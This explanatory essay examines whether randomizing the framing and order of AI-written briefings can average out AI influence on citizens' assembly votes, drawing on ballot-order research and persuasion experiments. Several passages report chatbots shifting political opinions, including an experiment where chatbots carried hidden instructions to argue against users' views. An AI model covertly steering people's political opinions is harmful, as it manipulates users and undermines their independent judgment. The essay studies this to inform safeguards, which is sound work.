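# Randomizing framings and presentation order across participants to average out AI influence

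## Order, framing and the ways of randomizing them

The organizers of a citizens' assembly pick members of the public by lottery, aiming for a group that broadly resembles the population. The members hear evidence on a political question, discuss it, and agree on recommendations, often by vote. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide. A typical assembly has 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position*).

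*Beyond the Townhall* (2026) describes how members usually begin with an expert briefing, so that everyone starts from the same facts. AI systems can now do part of this work, and Chwalisz and colleagues report that practitioners are already trying them for summaries and learning materials. Democracy Technologies published an interview about AI and the French citizens' convention in which the interviewee describes feeding the record of the debates to a model, so that people outside the room can question it at their own pace. The interviewee likes that nobody edits the answers. This may well improve access, but it also means that the wording of every answer comes from one system.

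If an AI system briefs an assembly of 100 people before they vote on a proposal, any slant in its briefings points the same way for all of them. Members who read about the proposal separately might find it in a tabloid or hear of it through a trade union, and much of the slant would point in different directions. A human expert who writes the only briefing creates the same problem as the AI system. Organizers deal with that by vetting the expert's text for balance beforehand, but they can't vet answers that a model composes on the spot.

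In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most participants discussed policy proposals, drawn from a set of 65, while a control group discussed travel. Although nobody had instructed the models to persuade, about 44% of the people who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views, and the six models moved opinion in very similar ways. If an organizer switches suppliers, the new model may therefore influence participants in much the same way.

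Hewitt and colleagues don't regard this influence as harmful. The shifts tended to resemble those in earlier deliberative polls, in which researchers question a random sample of citizens before and after a structured discussion. A shared influence can be good, but the assembly's members can't easily tell whether it is, because they have no one who was briefed differently to compare notes with.

One proposed safeguard is to randomly vary the order or wording of the briefing from member to member, much as California draws a random alphabet to order candidates' names on its ballots. Organizers would hope that the effects of the different versions offset each other in the total. This is at least conceivable, since Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) found in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* that summaries stressing benefits and summaries stressing harms moved readers in opposite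 directions.

### Order effects and framing effects

An order effect is a change in people's answers or votes caused only by the order in which options or arguments appear. People who fill in a survey themselves tend to choose items near the top of a list, while people who hear the list over the telephone tend to choose items near the end, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. Earlier questions can also affect answers. In a December 2008 Pew poll, 88% of respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when that question came straight after one about George W. Bush's performance as president, compared with 78% when the Bush question did not come first.

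When AI writes a briefing, two orders can matter: the order of the points in the briefing (costs before benefits, say) and the order of the source material given to the model. Enríquez and colleagues cite work showing that the order of the input affects the summaries language models write. If so, shuffling the paragraphs that members see does not undo any effect the source order had on those paragraphs.

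A framing is a way of wording an issue or a choice of which aspects of it to stress. A framing effect is a change in answers or votes that depends on which framing people received. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) distinguishes two kinds of framing effect, and the difference matters when randomizing framings.

Equivalency framings state the same facts in different words. Druckman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One program had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the certain program was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When a second group read that "400 people will die"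 under the same program, 22% chose it. The change in wording lowered support by 50 percentage points, although anyone can work out either description from the other by subtraction.

Emphasis framings stress different considerations. Opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether people hear it described as a free speech issue or a public safety issue. People tend to support government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes. Neither version can be worked out from the other by subtraction. A member who reads about the taxes learns something that a member who reads about getting ahead does not, and may be right to vote differently because of it.

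The boundary between order and framing is not always clear. Druckman discusses an old survey question on whether the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters. Only 36% agreed when it came first, but 73% agreed when it followed a question on whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. This is strictly an order effect, but Druckman places it closer to emphasis framing because the earlier question brings to mind a new consideration, the norm of even-handedness. Moving an argument to the front of a briefing could work the same way.

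Randomizing equivalency framings doesn't deprive any participant of facts, but Brugman (2025) notes in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* that logically equivalent sentences can still convey different information. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters favor a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, hints at which side the speaker is on. Choosing the wording at random breaks the link between the wording and anyone's opinion, but readers who don't know it was chosen at random may still infer an opinion from it.

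Most of the framing in what an AI would write for an assembly is probably emphasis framing, because a briefing has to select what to include. Most of the evidence is also about emphasis framing. A review that Brugman cites found that it made up roughly nine in ten of the framings researchers had tested in political experiments.

### The designs

Any scheme that uses more than one framing needs a framing set, which is the list of framings that organizers can assign to participants. Each framing has a weight, which is either the share of participants who receive it or each participant's chance of receiving it. With two framings and an even split, both weights are one half. Schemes that vary only the order need a list of permitted orders and a weight for each.

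The baseline is one fixed version that everybody reads. Deliberative polls work this way, with materials that organizers have vetted for balance. A fixed version gives participants a common starting point and critics a single text to inspect, but any slant in the text reaches every participant.

In a shared draw, the organizers choose one order or framing at random for everyone. They might toss a coin on the morning of the session and give all 100 members the winning version. As long as the toss isn't rigged, nobody can decide in advance which framing the assembly reads. The members still have a text in common, but its slant reaches all of them.

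Individual randomization means a separate random choice for each participant. Pew Research Center randomizes the order of answer options this way in many of its surveys, so that no option comes early or late for all respondents. Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I Say Depends on How You Ask*, discuss also randomizing the framing of survey statements across respondents. In their experiment, framing could even reverse the sign of a relationship between people's attitudes and their other characteristics. Individual randomization is attractive for an assembly because opposite biases can offset each other within a single vote. According to Pew, however, randomizing does not eliminate order effects and only spreads the bias randomly.

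Rotation assigns orders by a fixed schedule instead of at random, so that each option appears in each position equally often across ballots, districts or participants. With three arguments, X, Y and Z, a third of the members read them in the order XYZ, a third as YZX and a third as ZXY. Each argument then comes first for exactly a third of the members, a balance that individual randomization reaches only approximately. But the schedule does not balance which argument follows which. Y comes directly after X in two of the three orders, and X never comes directly after Y, so if the preceding argument affects how members read the next one, some of that effect remains. Removing this imbalance takes all six possible orders. With five arguments there are 120 possible orders, more than the number of members in an assembly of 100.

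All the designs that split the room have a cost, which Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, points out in connection with AI systems that tailor background material to each person. People in the same discussion could end up working from different sets of facts, which makes common ground harder to find. The warning concerns tailoring, but it applies just as well to a random draw over emphasis framings. (It has less force where the versions differ only in order.)

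Giving each discussion table one version is a compromise. Organizers randomize between tables, so that people who talk to each other have read the same thing while the framings still vary across the room. A deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, on airport expansion and on sharing tax revenue between towns is a partial precedent. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to sixteen small groups, and then randomly assigned each group to one of two orders for the two issues. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) explains that their aim was to isolate the effect of the discussions on people's attitudes. They were not trying to protect the result from an order effect, but the experiment shows that organizers can run this kind of scheme at a real event.

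In the last design, two-sided presentation, each participant receives the competing framings together instead of being randomly assigned one. One framing still has to come first on the page, so organizers who choose this design may want to rotate the order as well.

None of these schemes changes the common lean, which is the part of an AI's influence that is present in every version in the framing set. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* gives an example of a possible source. Much of the internet is in English, so the particular concerns of people who speak other languages are less likely to be in the data developers use to train models. If a concern is missing from every version, reordering the versions will not add it.

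### A hundred members and two framings

The designs can be compared using an example in which an assembly of 100 people votes on a proposal by simple majority after reading an AI briefing. The proposal gets 40% support if they read framing A and 65% if they read framing B. These percentages come from a hypothetical case in Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), where an internet company asks its customers for permission to use their data. In that case, 40% give permission if they have to opt in and 65% if they have to opt out.

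| Members | Vote after framing A | Vote after framing B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | support | support |
| 35 | oppose | oppose |
| 25 | support | oppose |
| Total support | 65 | 40 |

The 25 people in the third row are frame-sensitive participants, meaning their vote depends on which framing they read. The other 75 vote the same way under either framing. The proposal passes with 65% support if everyone reads A, but fails with 40% if everyone reads B. So when everyone reads the same version, whoever chooses that version decides whether the proposal passes.

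If the organizers randomly give A to a share *w* of the members and B to the rest, average support is 40 + 25*w* percent. An even split makes the average 52.5%, though no actual vote can come out at that figure. If 12 of the frame-sensitive members read A, the proposal gets 52 votes, and if 13 do, it gets 53. Drawing one framing for everyone with even odds gives the same average, but the actual result will be either 65 or 40. The table doesn't show how the 25 would vote after a two-sided presentation, because it records only their votes after one framing alone.

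The example assumes that nobody supports the proposal only under B, so the framing moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Goldin and Reck call this frame monotonicity. The example also ignores whatever members say to each other between reading and voting. The table separates frame-sensitive members from the rest, which an organizer could not do from the ballots because each member reads only one version. A supporter who read A could belong to the 40 or to the 25.

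How much an assembly gains from randomizing framings depends on three things. The first is which of the AI's influences cancel when half the members read framing A and the other half read framing B. The second is how much the outcome then depends on chance, given that the proposal passes under one framing and fails under the other. The third is who chose A and B from everything an AI could have written about the proposal.

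## Rotated and randomized ballots

Election officials were dealing with order effects long before AI briefings existed. California has drawn the order of candidates' names at random since 1975, and Tasmania has rotated names since 1980. Because chance determines who is listed first, researchers can measure how much being first affects a candidate's vote. Ballots are an easier case than briefings, though, because moving a name up a list gives voters no new information about the candidate.

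### The California procedure

Until 1975, incumbents came first on the ballot in most statewide elections in California, and the city of Santa Monica used the same rule for its council. Two challengers for council seats sued the city in 1973. The trial judge found that candidates at the top of the ballot have a significant advantage. The city appealed to the California Supreme Court and lost. In *Gould v. Grubb*, Justice Tobriner (1975) wrote for a unanimous court that reserving the top position for incumbents dilutes the votes of everyone who supports a challenger. In a close race, a candidate with fewer deliberate supporters could win on the votes of people who didn't know or care who was running.

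The city argued that most voters want to find the incumbent quickly. Tobriner replied that the ballot could simply label the incumbent. A brief supporting the city added that somebody has to come first, so it might as well be the incumbent. Tobriner rejected this too, partly because rotation can "largely eliminate the distorting effects of ballot placement". The court also struck down alphabetical order, which always favors candidates whose names begin with early letters.

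The state legislature then adopted the procedure that Ho and Imai (2008) describe in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*. Before each election, officials put each letter of the alphabet into its own opaque capsule, all identical, then shake the capsules in a container and draw them one at a time in public. The order of the draw becomes a new alphabet, which officials use to alphabetize the candidates' names. If Campbell and Carlson are running for the same office, their order depends on whether M or R was drawn first.

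For statewide offices, the randomly drawn alphabet sets the order of names in the first of California's 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the first name from the previous district moves to the end and the others move up one place. The draw takes place after the list of candidates is settled, so nobody can decide to run because the drawn order favors them.

### Equal chances and equal exposure

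Drawing an alphabet at random gives every candidate a chance of being listed first, while rotating the names spreads the first position among them. A typical city council or school board race in California uses only the drawn alphabet, so one candidate is listed first on every ballot. This can affect policy as well as votes. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) cites research on California school boards in which educators were more likely to win when the draw put them first. Where they won, teachers' salaries rose and fewer charter schools opened.

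In a statewide race, rotation puts each candidate first on the ballot in some districts. With five candidates, each is first in 16 of the 80 districts. With seven, the districts don't divide evenly, so three candidates are first in 12 districts each and four are first in 11 each.

Rotating the ballot by district cannot give every candidate a turn at the top when there are more candidates than districts. In California's 2003 recall election, 135 people ran for governor across 80 districts, so 55 of them were never listed first. Ho and Imai, in *Randomization Inference With Natural Experiments*, looked at the 121 areas where the ballot ran to more than one page. Robinson, who was first in the randomly drawn alphabetical order, was on the first page in only 6 of them, while Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was 74th in that order, was on the first page in 38.

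A random draw doesn't guarantee equal chances either. Suppose Adams, Allen and Brown are running in California. B is drawn before A half the time, so Brown has a one-in-two chance of the top position, while Adams and Allen each have a one-in-four chance.

North Carolina's method is also uneven, but in a different way. According to the Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), officials there draw a starting letter and keep the rest of the alphabet in its usual order. If the candidates are Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams, Tawa comes first if the letter is from M to T, a 31% chance, while Williams comes first only if it is U, V or W, a 12% chance. North Carolina also decides at random whether to reverse the alphabet. If both directions are equally likely, each candidate's chance of coming first is between 17% and 25%, compared with an equal share of 20%.

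Organizers could easily make the same mistake with framings. If a set has two economic framings and one moral framing, and they toss a coin to choose between economic and moral, the moral framing gets half the weight.

### How much the top position is worth

Ho and Imai collected results for 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. For each candidate, they compared the vote share in districts where that candidate was listed first on the ballot with the share everywhere else. The table shows some of the average gains from being listed first, in percentage points. For party primaries, the figures are shares of the party's own vote.

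| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Ho and Imai found that being listed first had no detectable effect for major-party candidates in general elections, but their standard errors were about half a point, so they couldn't rule out a gain of up to about one point. In primaries, major-party candidates generally gained between one and three points. In 7 of 59 primaries, the runner-up's gain from being listed first may have exceeded the winner's margin.

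Ho and Imai attribute the pattern to the effort of reading. A voter who knows little about the candidates may stop at the first acceptable name. Party labels help such a voter in a general election, but not in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. The only nonpartisan office in the data, the state superintendent of education, has no labels even in the general election.

Other researchers have found larger effects. The MIT Election Lab's October 2026 overview summarizes a study by Koppell and Steen of New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, in which candidates did better when listed first in almost 90% of contests. But Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen found that in California's 1998 general election, some candidates lost votes by being listed first, and candidates listed last gained votes about as often as those listed first.

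Krosnick, Miller and Tichy found that in the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush did 9.5 points better in the California districts where he was first on the ballot than in those where he was last. Ho and Imai think this is an artifact of the rotation. There were seven candidates, so Bush was first in every seventh district, and the districts run in sequence from north to south. Republican registration varied across ballot positions in almost the same way as Bush's vote, even though people registered before the election and the order of names can't have influenced them. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other places, instead of only with last place, the difference fell to about one point.

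If voters in some districts are more inclined to pick the top name, candidates gain more from being listed first there, and one draw decides who is listed first in all 80 districts. A separate draw in each district would remove any systematic link between ballot position and type of district, although some imbalance would remain by chance. An organizer who rotates briefings among the members of an assembly should therefore not hand them out in an order that reflects where members live or whom they came with.

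In *Ballot order effects in the news*, the statistician Gelman (2019) discusses a claim from a Florida court case that being listed first on the ballot gave the governor's party five extra percentage points. He found this implausible for a governor's race, having earlier said that one point was about the most he would believe for a presidential election. But he was willing to believe 0.4 points, which was the margin in Florida's 2018 race for governor, and he favors rotating or randomizing names anyway because it is cheap and easy. This seems right even if the largest estimates are wrong, because a small effect can decide a close election.

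Ballot order seems to have little effect on propositions, on which people vote yes or no. In California, approval falls by about half a point with each step down the ballot, but the state's rules long put the legislature's proposals above those from citizens' petitions. Voters passed 72% of the legislature's proposals between 1958 and 2014 and only 37% of the citizens' proposals, so the more popular ones already tended to be at the top. Texas has assigned positions to its propositions by lottery since 1986, and across 240 of them the correlation between position and approval was −0.01, or practically zero. There is some evidence of a small effect in San Diego County, where approval is about 0.12 points lower when the whole block of propositions sits one place further down.

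The contrast makes sense because candidates for one office compete for a single mark, and a voter who stops reading early never gets to the later names. Each proposition gets its own yes or no vote, so a tired voter can skip it without helping the one above. An assembly that votes yes or no on a series of proposals probably needn't worry much about their order on the voting form, but it would have more reason to if members had to choose one option from a long list. Neither result is much evidence about the order of arguments within a briefing, which can affect what members think of a proposal before they see the form.

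### Robson rotation and the problem of neighbors

Tasmania's method, Robson rotation, is named after Neil Robson, the politician who promoted it. Hawkey (2008), in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, explains that the ballot paper has as many versions as there are candidates in a column, and that printers collate them so that consecutive papers show different orders. Consecutive voters at a polling place therefore usually get different versions. Because every polling place has a mixture, the method avoids California's difficulty with districts.

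Robson's versions also arrange the names differently from a simple rotation. With five candidates, the two methods produce these ballots, with the names on each ballot read from top to bottom.

| Version | California's rotation | Robson rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| 2 | B C D E A | B D A E C |
| 3 | C D E A B | C A E B D |
| 4 | D E A B C | D E B C A |
| 5 | E A B C D | E C D A B |

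Under either method, each candidate occupies each position exactly once. But under California's method, B comes directly below A in four of the five versions, and A and C are never next to each other. Robson rotation mixes the neighbors better, with every pair of candidates adjacent in exactly two versions. It still doesn't balance which candidates appear directly below which others, since only B and E ever appear directly below A.

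This matters in Tasmania because voters number the candidates in order of preference, and some number their party's column straight down. When officials exclude a candidate with too few votes, that candidate's ballots pass to the next preference. If B is excluded, all the straight-down ballots with B at the top go to D. D then has the straight-down votes from two of the five versions, while A, C and E each have the votes from one.

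Whether this changes results depends on how many people vote that way. In a survey of ballots from two Tasmanian divisions in 2006, 8.3% of ballots for the three main parties ran straight down the party's column. In the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which also uses Robson rotation, the figure in a 1998 sample was 22.6%, and the ACT's electoral commission concluded that such votes had helped two members get elected. However, some of these voters may have preferred the candidates in the order printed. Hawkey reports that stronger candidates received up to three times as many straight-down votes as weaker ones, which is hard to explain if all the voters were indifferent between candidates.

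The ACT responded by increasing the number of versions to 60 for a column of five candidates and 420 for a column of seven. Using every possible order would take 120 and 5,040 versions. Hawkey also discusses printing each original version a second time with the order of the names below the top one reversed. This remedy needs fewer versions, only twice the original number, and at least halves the advantage that one candidate can inherit from another.

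A candidate's neighbors on the ballot can also matter when voters mark only one name. In *Who Misvotes?*, Shue and Luttmer (2009) found that minor candidates' vote shares in the 2003 California recall almost doubled when their names were next to a major candidate's, probably because people who wanted the major candidate marked the wrong name. The gains were larger in precincts with more poor or poorly educated voters, so a major candidate who is popular in such places loses more votes to neighboring candidates. Simple rotation does little about this because most names keep the same neighbors from one district to the next.

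When Alaska Senator Dan Sullivan ran for re-election in 2026, his challengers included a Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., and the MIT Election Lab notes that the state's randomized rotation could put the two next to each other. The Alaska Supreme Court allowed the challenger to stay on the primary ballot. Officials then labeled the senator as the incumbent and printed the two men's names differently, which addressed the confusion more directly than any reordering could.

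Suppose organizers rotate five arguments in a briefing the way California rotates candidates, and the second argument, B, rebuts the first, A. Four-fifths of the members then read B immediately after A. The other fifth read B first and reach A only after three unrelated arguments. Each argument appears in every position equally often, but most members read a reply immediately after A, and none read one immediately after B.

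### Equal exposure without equal benefit

Even a perfectly balanced rotation doesn't help all candidates equally, because some gain more than others from being listed first. The best evidence comes from Freeder and colleagues, who studied 29,076 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021. On average, being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points and their chance of winning by about five points.

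Freeder and colleagues compared candidates by race and gender, which they inferred mostly by running the candidates' names through software. Being listed first raised a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine percentage points and a white man's by just under 2.5. The differences in vote share were smaller. Non-white candidates gained 1.9 points and white candidates 1.2, while the difference between women and men was not statistically significant.

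They attribute this to voters' tendency to overlook candidates who are less familiar or have less money, so these candidates gain more from being noticed. The details mostly fit. The racial gap disappeared among incumbents, whom voters already know, and was small in local elections held separately from national ones, when voters are probably better informed. In the most Republican quarter of counties, being listed first gained non-white candidates about three points and white candidates about one. In the most Democratic quarter, the gain hardly differed by race.

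Most of these races used a shared draw, so one candidate got the whole benefit of being listed first. Rotating the order among five candidates would shrink the gap, because each would be first on only a fifth of the ballots. If the same estimates applied, this would add about 0.38 points to a non-white candidate's total and 0.24 to a white candidate's, compared with never being first, and the difference of 0.14 points would decide very few elections.

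The difference also isn't obviously unfair. If voters would otherwise pass over a candidate for reasons unrelated to merit, a larger gain from the top position could offset part of that disadvantage. Rotation alone can't resolve this, because it equalizes only how often people see each candidate first, not how they react. Similarly, giving two framings equal weight does not make them equally persuasive.

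### Costs and current practice

In the Santa Monica case, the challengers asked for rotated ballots, or for a lottery if rotation was impossible. The trial judge found that printers couldn't produce rotated ballots in time and ordered the lottery. The Center for Civic Design recommends that a state begin with one randomized alphabet for all contests, because this makes ballots easier to proofread and audit. It treats rotation as a possible later step. For the drawing, it prefers bingo cages and lottery machines to computer programs because the public can see how the cages and machines work.

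Hawkey's paper shows why more elaborate schemes are harder to administer. A Tasmanian ballot with one column of three candidates and another of four already needs 12 versions. With thousands of versions, misprints become more likely and officials need more time to check the papers before postal voting starts. They must also mix the versions evenly in every bundle, or some candidates will have an advantage at particular polling places. Showing briefings on a screen removes the cost of printing, but somebody still has to check the versions, and there is far more to check if an AI system rewrites the text each time than if only the order of names changes.

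Random ballot orders may also disadvantage voters. Freeder and colleagues cite research from Australia and South Korea that associates these orders with more invalid votes. In Australia, the increase was small and appeared when the random order differed most from one that ranked candidates by their previous strength.

Ballot order rules vary across the United States. The most common methods are a random lottery and an order based on party, according to the MIT Election Lab, but some ballots still list incumbents first or follow the order in which candidates filed. Freeder and colleagues count thirteen states that fully randomize the order, most of which began doing so in 2019 or later. Wyoming instead gives the better position to the party that won the previous election. Darren Grant examined nearly five decades of elections under this rule and found that the position was worth two or more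 percentage points to the favored candidate.

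## When opposite presentations cancel

Like ballot rotation, randomizing framings relies on the effects of different versions offsetting each other. These effects rarely cancel exactly, so some influence usually remains in the average.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Let *e*(*f*) be the effect of framing *f*, meaning the change in average support when members read *f* instead of receiving no AI briefing. The effect of any framing in the set has two parts:

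*e*(*f*) = *c* + *b*(*f*)

The first part, *c*, is the average effect over the whole framing set. The second, *b*(*f*), is the amount by which framing *f* differs from that average. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so if every framing has equal weight, the *b* terms cancel in the total and only *c* remains. This is the common lean expressed as a number. (Unequal weights would leave some of *b* in the result.)

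In the assembly of 100, the proposal gets 65% support after framing A and 40% after framing B. Suppose it would get 50% with no briefing. Then *e*(A) is +15 points and *e*(B) is −10, which makes *c* +2.5 and the two *b* terms +12.5 and −12.5. An even split between the framings cancels the *b* terms, but the remaining 2.5 points could still be enough to pass a proposal that would otherwise have tied.

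The organizers could estimate the difference between A and B by comparing the two halves of the room. They couldn't estimate *c* without a separate control group, because everyone in the assembly received a briefing.

The value of *c* also depends on which framings are in the set. Suppose the organizers add a framing C, under which only 35% support the proposal. Now *c* is the average of +15, −10 and −15, or about −3.3, and average support falls from 52.5% to 46.7%. Although the text of A has not changed, *b*(A) rises from 12.5 to 18.3. So organizers cannot measure *c* once for an AI system and then subtract it from results obtained with a different set of framings.

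Anything the model puts into every version contributes to the common lean *c*, but *c* is also positive if A is more persuasive than B, even if the versions have no sentences in common.

### A complete list and an open one

Order is the favorable case for averaging because all the possible orders can be listed. Three arguments, X, Y and Z, have exactly six orders. Swapping the labels X and Y leaves the same six, so a scheme that uses all of them equally often can't favor one of those arguments over the other. When there are more orders than members, random draws from the full list still give every order the same chance. In either case, *c* is well defined as the effect of the arguments themselves, averaged over every possible order.

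When every order of the arguments is equally likely, the side with more arguments opens more often. If X and Y support the proposal and Z opposes it, a supporting argument comes first in four of the six orders. To have each side open equally often, organizers would have to randomize the order of the sides first, and then the order of the arguments within each side.

It is impossible to list every framing. A briefing on an airport expansion could stress jobs, noise, the climate, fairness between neighborhoods or something else. Even to weight framings equally, organizers must first decide whether, say, noise and night flights count as one framing or two. Equal weights are the natural choice for presentation orders because X and Y are symmetric, but framings such as jobs and noise are not interchangeable in this way.

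The possible wordings are easier to list in full for equivalency framings, since "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" form an obvious pair. But a writer could also say that a third of the people will live, or give both numbers in one sentence.

An AI system can at least produce many wordings of one framing, so that organizers don't depend on a single text. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a slightly different message for each participant, so that the incidental details of one message would not drive the results. The core arguments stayed much the same. An assembly could average out the effects of incidental wording in the same way, but any influence of the arguments themselves would remain in *c*.

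The largest experiment on AI persuasion shows how much an average effect can depend on which strategies are included. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in the UK talked to models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. Conversations that concentrated on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some strategies, such as moral reframing, did worse than this basic instruction. Leaving out the weakest strategies would have raised the average effect without changing any message.

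### AI summaries that stress benefits or harms

The experiment by Xu and colleagues on AI search summaries tests fairly directly whether opposite framings cancel. 2,004 Americans looked at a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o that stressed either the benefits or the harms, while a control group saw only the results. Everything in the summaries was already on the page.

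The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people relative to the control group, on six-point scales. Positive numbers are movements toward the side that stresses benefits, and negative numbers toward the side that stresses harms. The averages in the last column are midpoints of the two estimates in Xu and colleagues' paper and don't appear in the paper itself.

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary | Average with an even mix |
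| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue attitudes | +0.375 | −0.398 | −0.01 |
| Policy support | +0.063 | −0.340 | −0.14 |

For attitudes (how good or bad people thought the product was), the effects of the two summaries cancel almost perfectly in an even mix. For policy support, nearly all the change came from the harm summary, and an even mix leaves about two-fifths of that summary's effect. The two summaries did not differ significantly in strength (p = .097), so *c*, which is half the sum of their effects, did not differ significantly from zero. The p-value implies a plausible range for *c* from about −0.3 to just above zero, so the data are consistent with complete cancellation but also with a remainder twice as large as the estimate.

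The policy questions were about restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. Harms may bear directly on whether to restrict a product, while benefits may mostly give people a reason to buy it. If so, two framings that are balanced for one question can be unbalanced for another. This matters for assemblies because they usually vote on policies.

Xu and colleagues also varied where the summary appeared, and a summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle. Placement made no detectable difference to policy support or to what people intended to do. The average attitude was 3.43 in the control group. With the summary at the top, it was 3.89 for the benefits framing and 2.92 for the harms framing, a gap of 0.97. With the summary in the middle, it was 3.74 and 3.17, a gap of 0.57. In both positions, the midpoint between the two framings is within 0.03 of the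 control average. Moving the summary up therefore strengthened both framings by similar amounts, and an even mix of the two would still cancel.

Opposite framings would not cancel if each framing always had its own position. With every benefit summary at the top and every harm summary in the middle, the midpoint would be 3.53, or 0.10 above the control group. Organizers who vary both the order and the framing of a briefing therefore need to randomize them separately, or at least use every combination equally often.

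The effects also varied with the reader. Benefit summaries had more influence on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic, while familiarity made less difference to the effect of harm summaries. An even mix of the two would therefore shift newcomers' attitudes further toward the benefits than those of people who know the subject. Greater trust in AI increased the effect of benefit summaries on attitudes and of harm summaries on policy support. Organizers who test their framings on the general public can't assume the balance will hold after members have spent two weekends learning about the topic.

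### Opposite instructions, unequal effects

If an organizer instructs a model to argue for a proposal in one text and against it in another, the two texts may not be balanced. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot in everyday life. For some of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The models worked arguments for the payment into ordinary conversations more easily than arguments against it. When they argued against it, they often acknowledged its benefits first, but when they argued for it, they often left out the drawbacks.

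In the same experiment, another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. It moved supporters of a basic income away from the policy by 0.42 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary) and opponents toward it by 0.22. Arguing against everyone's existing view in the same way can therefore affect the two sides unequally. This doesn't show that the arguments against the policy were better, because the supporters and opponents were different people.

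The size of *b* depends heavily on the setting. On average, the one open conversation shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted them by 0.034, partly because the subject never came up in conversation for 40% of the people in the hidden condition. An assembly briefing is closer to the open conversation in that every member reads about the proposal. In another test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Those whose chatbot presented a positive view ended up 0.168 standard deviations more favorable than those whose chatbot presented a balanced one, and some of the difference remained three weeks later.

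Sometimes there is little to cancel because the framings have similar effects. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), job seekers received a recommendation, such as broadening their search to other sectors, as direct advice, as a description of what similar people did, or with a note about common biases. All three versions gave the same information and had approximately the same effects. Averaging such framings does no harm, but it removes hardly any influence.

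### When one framing moves people both ways

The examples so far have assumed frame monotonicity, meaning that a framing moves everyone it affects in the same direction. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a small study, gives some reason to doubt this. In it, 336 Americans each discussed the US defense budget with one of three chatbots, which argued for cuts, argued for an increase or stayed neutral. All three used the same budget facts, and both persuasive chatbots appealed to fiscal responsibility. Participants stated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after the discussion.

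| Participants | Chatbot for cuts | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot for an increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatives | 12 up, 8 down (of 35) | 9 up, 6 down (of 35) | 16 up, 4 down (of 33) |
| Moderates | 3 up, 8 down (of 18) | 6 up, 2 down (of 19) | 8 up, 6 down (of 20) |
| Liberals | 5 up, 16 down (of 46) | 9 up, 9 down (of 68) | 23 up, 7 down (of 62) |

Among liberals, the net movement was 24% of participants toward less spending after talking to the chatbot for cuts and 26% toward more spending after talking to the other persuasive chatbot, so an even mix of the two would roughly cancel. Among conservatives, the net movement was toward more spending with both chatbots. The same pair of framings can therefore have a *c* close to zero in one group and well above zero in another.

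Wise and colleagues interpret the conservatives' reaction as a backfire effect, in which an argument that conflicts with people's values moves them in the opposite direction. The evidence for this is weak, because nine conservatives also moved up after the neutral conversation, and the difference between 9 and 12 people could easily be chance. Wise and colleagues also describe 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that argued for an increase as showing this effect, but their table lists those 32 as unchanged, and only seven moved down.

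The effects may also be unequal because people near one end of a scale have little room to move further toward it. Of those 62 liberals, 46 started at three or below on the eight-point scale, so an argument for more spending could move them much further than an argument for less.

Whether an even mix of the two chatbots lowers or raises preferred spending depends on what organizers would have offered instead. In the study, preferred spending changed by an average of −0.444 points after the chatbot for cuts and +0.181 after the chatbot for an increase, so an even mix would lower it by about 0.13 points. But preferred spending also fell by 0.252 after the neutral conversation, so the even mix would raise it by about 0.12 compared with that conversation.

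### Keeping an AI from choosing each person's framing

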